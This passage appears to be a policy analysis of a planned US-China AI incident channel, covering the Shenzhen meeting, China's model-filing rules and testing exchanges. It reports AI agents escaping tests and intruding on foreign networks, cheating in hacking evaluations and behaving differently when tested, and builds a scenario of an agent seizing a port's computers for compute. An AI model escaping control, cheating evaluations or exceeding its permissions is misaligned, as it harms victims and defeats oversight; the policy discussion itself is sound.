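The difference is mostly harmless, but it could cause confusion in an incident channel. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human, so an official who read "SI incident" that way might not report an ordinary agent that had broken into a foreign network. A shared definition would solve the problem, but neither government has published one.

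The September statements commit the two countries to very little. They contain no limits on development, no promise to test models and no deadline for opening the incident channel. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the Chinese readout also described a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. It is unclear how the memorandum would connect to the AI channel. A connection would be useful because the military might be the first to treat an AI accident as an attack.

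### The Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government had mentioned this in September. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes a narrower version from the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

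The first version covers every military decision, including a drone's choice of a single target, while the second covers only major operations. Neither defines "involved". A commander who approves each target is involved, but one who switches on an autonomous weapon and leaves it running for a week is arguably involved too.

China's published account does not confirm the agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's call for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military decisions. Xi may have accepted the military principle in private, or Bessent may have read too much into a general remark. The 2024 nuclear commitment is narrower but much firmer evidence of agreement, because both governments published it.

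The exchange promised for November also probably did not take place as a separate meeting, since neither government had reported one by early December. The two presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen and may regard that as the exchange. But they also had to cover trade and Taiwan, which would have left little time for the details of an incident channel or model testing.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They are expected to discuss mainly tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce. Neither government has announced an AI agreement for the meeting. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any progress on AI is more likely to come from the two leaders' talks than from the summit's joint statement.

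### How an incident channel might work

The plans for the channel are still vague. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported that, a week after agreeing to establish the channel, the United States was still preparing to propose an emergency notification system. In mid-November, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Neither government has announced that the channel is in use.

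Under Bessent's idea, each country would warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. This suits closed models, which the developer runs and keeps usage records for, much better than open-weight models. If a criminal in a third country downloaded China's GLM-5.3 and used it to attack an American hospital, the Chinese government might learn of the attack from the news. Bessent said in November that attackers were using Chinese models. The duty to warn would need to depend on where an agent is running as well as on who built the model, and it would still be unclear who should report some incidents.

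The two countries would also need to agree on what counts as an incident. The American proposal in September covered threats to national security, while the published agreement refers only to "incidents". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which events would be serious enough or what each side would have to report.

A very low reporting threshold would make the channel useless. UK AISI found cheating in all its hacking evaluations in July 2026, and a foreign government does not need to hear about each case. If the threshold required deaths or major damage, most warnings would come too late. One reasonable rule would be to report any AI system that enters a computer in the other country without permission, or that tampers with software both countries use. In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian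 government portal. The rule would cover a similar incident involving a Chinese portal.

Even if the two governments can reach each other quickly, a company first has to notice the problem, work out which systems its agent has reached and tell its own government, which then has to decide what to disclose. When UK AISI's agents acted outside their test in July, its staff took about three days to find out. China's general rules on network security require operators to report serious incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. These deadlines are much shorter than those in California's law on frontier models. The Chinese victim of an American accident could therefore alert its government well before the American developer alerted the US government.

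After a warning, the receiving government would want to know which machines to check, how to recognise the agent and whether it was still running. The sending government would want an assurance that the other would not retaliate while they investigated. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union could serve as a model. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and to make every effort to render the weapon harmless. A similar agreement on AI could require the responsible country both to warn about the agent and to stop it.

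### A scenario to test the hotline comparison

Some commentators have compared the AI channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The real hotline between Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1963, carried written messages by teleprinter. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, diplomatic messages had taken hours to arrive. The dedicated line shortened the delay, and written messages allowed time for careful translation.

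Suppose an American company is testing an agent's hacking ability and the agent escapes onto the internet. Looking for more computing power, it breaks into the network of a Chinese port. The port's staff notice the break-in ten hours later. They find stolen passwords, unfamiliar attack code and traffic from rented American servers, and alert the Chinese authorities within an hour. The American company takes three days to discover what has happened, as UK AISI did in July.

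For 61 hours (72 − 11), Chinese officials have evidence that looks like an American attack, and the United States has nothing to report because it does not know about the accident. A channel used only for warnings from the responsible side would carry nothing during this most dangerous period. The channel would help much more if China could use it to ask whether the agent was American and the United States had promised to check with its developers and reply within a few hours.

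A reply might not be believed. Suppose Chinese analysts think there is an 80% chance that the intrusion is a deliberate attack. They also think that the United States would claim an accident in 90% of real accidents and, as a cover story, in 60% of real attacks. After hearing the claim, they should put the probability of an attack at

(0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.73

A bare denial has lowered it only from 80% to 73%. Now suppose the American message also lists every machine the agent entered, describes the tools it used and explains how to remove it. A real attacker would rarely send such a message, because it would give up the access that the attack had gained. If the analysts think it would follow only 5% of real attacks, but still 90% of accidents, the result is

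(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.18

The probabilities are invented, but they show why the content of a warning matters more than the telephone line. After the first message, an attack is still the most likely explanation, while the second message makes an accident a much more likely one.

The Cold War comparison is misleading in two other ways. A nuclear missile could arrive in about half an hour, so leaders needed to communicate within minutes. A break-in at a port seldom forces a decision that quickly, so officials have time to investigate. But it was usually clear who owned a missile, whereas an agent may run on servers in several countries and use a model that its operator downloaded. The government of the country where the model was developed may know nothing about the agent.

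Past crises between the United States and China also suggest that a working hotline may go unanswered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Using the hotline routinely might make this less likely. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular drills between American and Chinese staff who know one another could reveal a missing contact or a badly translated term when nothing is at stake.

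### What testers could exchange

Testing methods range from ordinary laboratory practice to closely guarded secrets. Two governments could safely compare how they isolate a test computer, check automatic graders or decide when a model has had enough attempts. They would have to withhold working attacks on real software, the threshold at which the NSA considers a model dangerous, and the questions that reveal knowledge of weapons.

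China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports suggestions from a discussion at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, on 6 October. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed technical exchanges on loss of control and on models that behave differently when they recognise a test. He also raised the design of sandboxes that can contain an agent. Both countries have an obvious interest in better sandboxes after the escapes of summer 2026, and such sandboxes do little to help anyone attack a rival.

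Elicitation methods are harder to share. An American tester could teach a Chinese tester how to get more accurate scores from a model, but the same prompts and tools might also make the model a better hacker. A description of how a model tried to cheat would be safer to share, although even this could help a developer train a model to hide the behaviour.

The two countries could begin with a joint test of a model available to both, as the network of institutes did in 2024. Each could download the same Chinese open-weight model, run the same public tests and exchange complete logs. This would give their testers a shared method to use if the governments later wanted to check a more important claim, though neither side would learn how dangerous the other's secret models were.

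### Who tests models in China

No single Chinese body corresponds to CAISI. The closest in name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. The association is a natural contact for foreign institutes, but it is not a government testing centre with its own large staff.

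The Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT might be a better partner for discussing test methods. The laboratory published a framework for managing frontier risks in 2025 and tested models for dangers including hacking and loss of control. But it also develops models, so American officials might hesitate to show it how they test theirs. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, has much more power over companies, but it has mainly regulated online content and services.

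American officials would probably have to talk to several of these Chinese bodies. China has a similar problem, because CAISSI has tested models from both countries, but Bessent's Treasury leads the talks and the NSA decides which models the American framework covers. Neither government has said which technical staff would take part in the dialogue.

### China's filing system

Unlike the United States, China already requires many developers to go through a government check before offering a model to the public. The rules have applied since August 2023 to generative AI services in mainland China that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most public chatbots. The process works roughly as follows:

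1. The company assesses the service itself or hires an assessor.
2. It sends the results to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration, with information about its training data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. Provincial officials review the documents and test the service, then pass the application to the national office.
4. If the national office accepts the filing, it registers the service, and the company can offer it to the public.

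By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process. A technical document from February 2024, the basis for a later national standard, sets out what assessors check. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the service's answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

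The 31 risks are mostly about content and include violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, breaches of commercial secrecy and infringement of people's rights. The tests check how the service answers questions. They don't place an agent on a cyber range, so a model could pass and still be able to take over a company's network.

The filing rules also exempt AI that a company researches or develops but does not offer to the public in China. An agent could therefore escape during an internal test before the company had filed anything. The European AI Act has a similar gap. Because the filing rules mainly concern services, they are poorly suited to open-weight models that people abroad download and run themselves.

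China has paid more attention to frontier risks since then. A voluntary framework published in September 2025 under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance lists loss of control among the dangers. Z.ai's decision to delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 suggests that at least one developer also takes hacking seriously. But neither is a compulsory government test of dangerous abilities.

The United States and China have quite different practices for testing models before release, which Bessent talks about exchanging. China has a compulsory check that concentrates on speech, while the United States has a voluntary one that concentrates on hacking. Without either country having to adopt the other's rules, American testers could learn how China's government runs compulsory checks on hundreds of services, and Chinese officials could learn from the United States how to test agents.

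### Unofficial talks

Scientists have met more regularly than governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) brought Chinese and Western researchers together in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. In Beijing they recommended "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human approval and carrying out serious cyber-attacks on its own. The Shanghai participants, who included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and Andrew Yao, one of China's leading computer scientists, discussed the risk that AI systems might deceive the people who control them.

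The scientists' meetings have produced more specific proposals than the official talks, partly because scientists do not speak for their governments and can be candid. But they cannot make their governments act. The Beijing red lines had no means of enforcement, and by 2026 models could carry out complete attacks on simulated networks.

*International AI safety dialogues*, from the think tank IAPS, suggests that participants in such meetings keep who said what confidential, and perhaps name only some of those attending. A published summary can still show that experts in both countries share a concern. Secrecy makes it easier for someone close to a government to speak, but it makes the meeting less credible to people who were not there.

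Former officials and policy experts have suggested at public events what the governments should do next. At the Brookings discussion, Kyle Chan recommended "selective sharing", starting with limited information about incidents, some of it already public. A detailed treaty on disclosure could come later, if at all. Chan also stressed that the dialogue needs to be official because Chinese participants need approval from the top leadership. Chan and Sheehan hoped the November meeting would lead to a regular dialogue and a way to communicate about cross-border incidents.

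James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, was more cautious. He thought arms control was the wrong framework for now, because the two countries perceive the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations require. He suggested discussing standards, principles and guidelines instead. This seems right for the moment, since the two governments have not agreed on what an incident is and are a long way from counting or limiting dangerous models.

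### Do the talks help a rival?

The best argument for the talks is that they could prevent a serious mistake without requiring either country to trust the other. Even if the two countries continue to compete, a prompt and detailed explanation in the port scenario helps China remove the agent and lets the United States avoid retaliation for something its government did not do.

Some former American officials also defend the talks as a source of intelligence. Jeannette Chu, who worked on export controls at the embassy in Beijing, said that dialogue lets the United States see China's progress and failures. Without it, she argued, Americans could not understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it gives Chinese officials a strong reason to reveal as little as possible. They can also use the meetings to learn about the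 United States.

Dialogue could give away sensitive information, but the risk depends on what the two sides discuss. A full incident report could reveal a model's abilities and a flaw in a company's security, while a general method for checking test logs reveals much less. Chan's selective sharing would limit the loss, as would a rule that incident reports contain only what the victim needs to protect itself. The United States already publishes much of its testing advice, so at least that part should not be too sensitive to discuss in a meeting.

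Another worry is that China could use talks to encourage American caution while its own developers caught up, or use the prospect of an agreement to ask for looser controls on chips. Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models only about 3% behind American ones on benchmark scores in October, compared with 15% earlier in the year. Benchmark percentages are a crude measure, but a narrow lead would make any delay more harmful to the United States.

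So far there is little sign that the dialogue has caused such a delay. It places no limits on either country's models or computing power. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved after the leaders met. If China hoped to gain access to more chips by agreeing to talks, it has not yet succeeded.

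The argument about time would become much stronger if the two countries discussed slowing development, because each would then need to know whether the other was secretly training a more powerful model. Neither the dialogue nor the channel provides a way to check. In an address to the United Nations Security Council in September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed systems for governments to verify one another's commitments, but the agreement that followed contains none.

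Political rivalry may limit even the modest talks now planned. Bessent, the main American advocate of the channel, warned in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race.

The warning, reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026), came less than two weeks before he met He Lifeng in New York. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their competition makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

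An incident channel would require less of the United States and China than joint action would. It needs a definition of an incident, staff who can answer at any hour and a promise to reply to questions. Each country could stop using it if the other abused it, and neither would have to slow down its own developers. On the public evidence, China has gained very little from the talks so far, and they have not yet produced a working channel.
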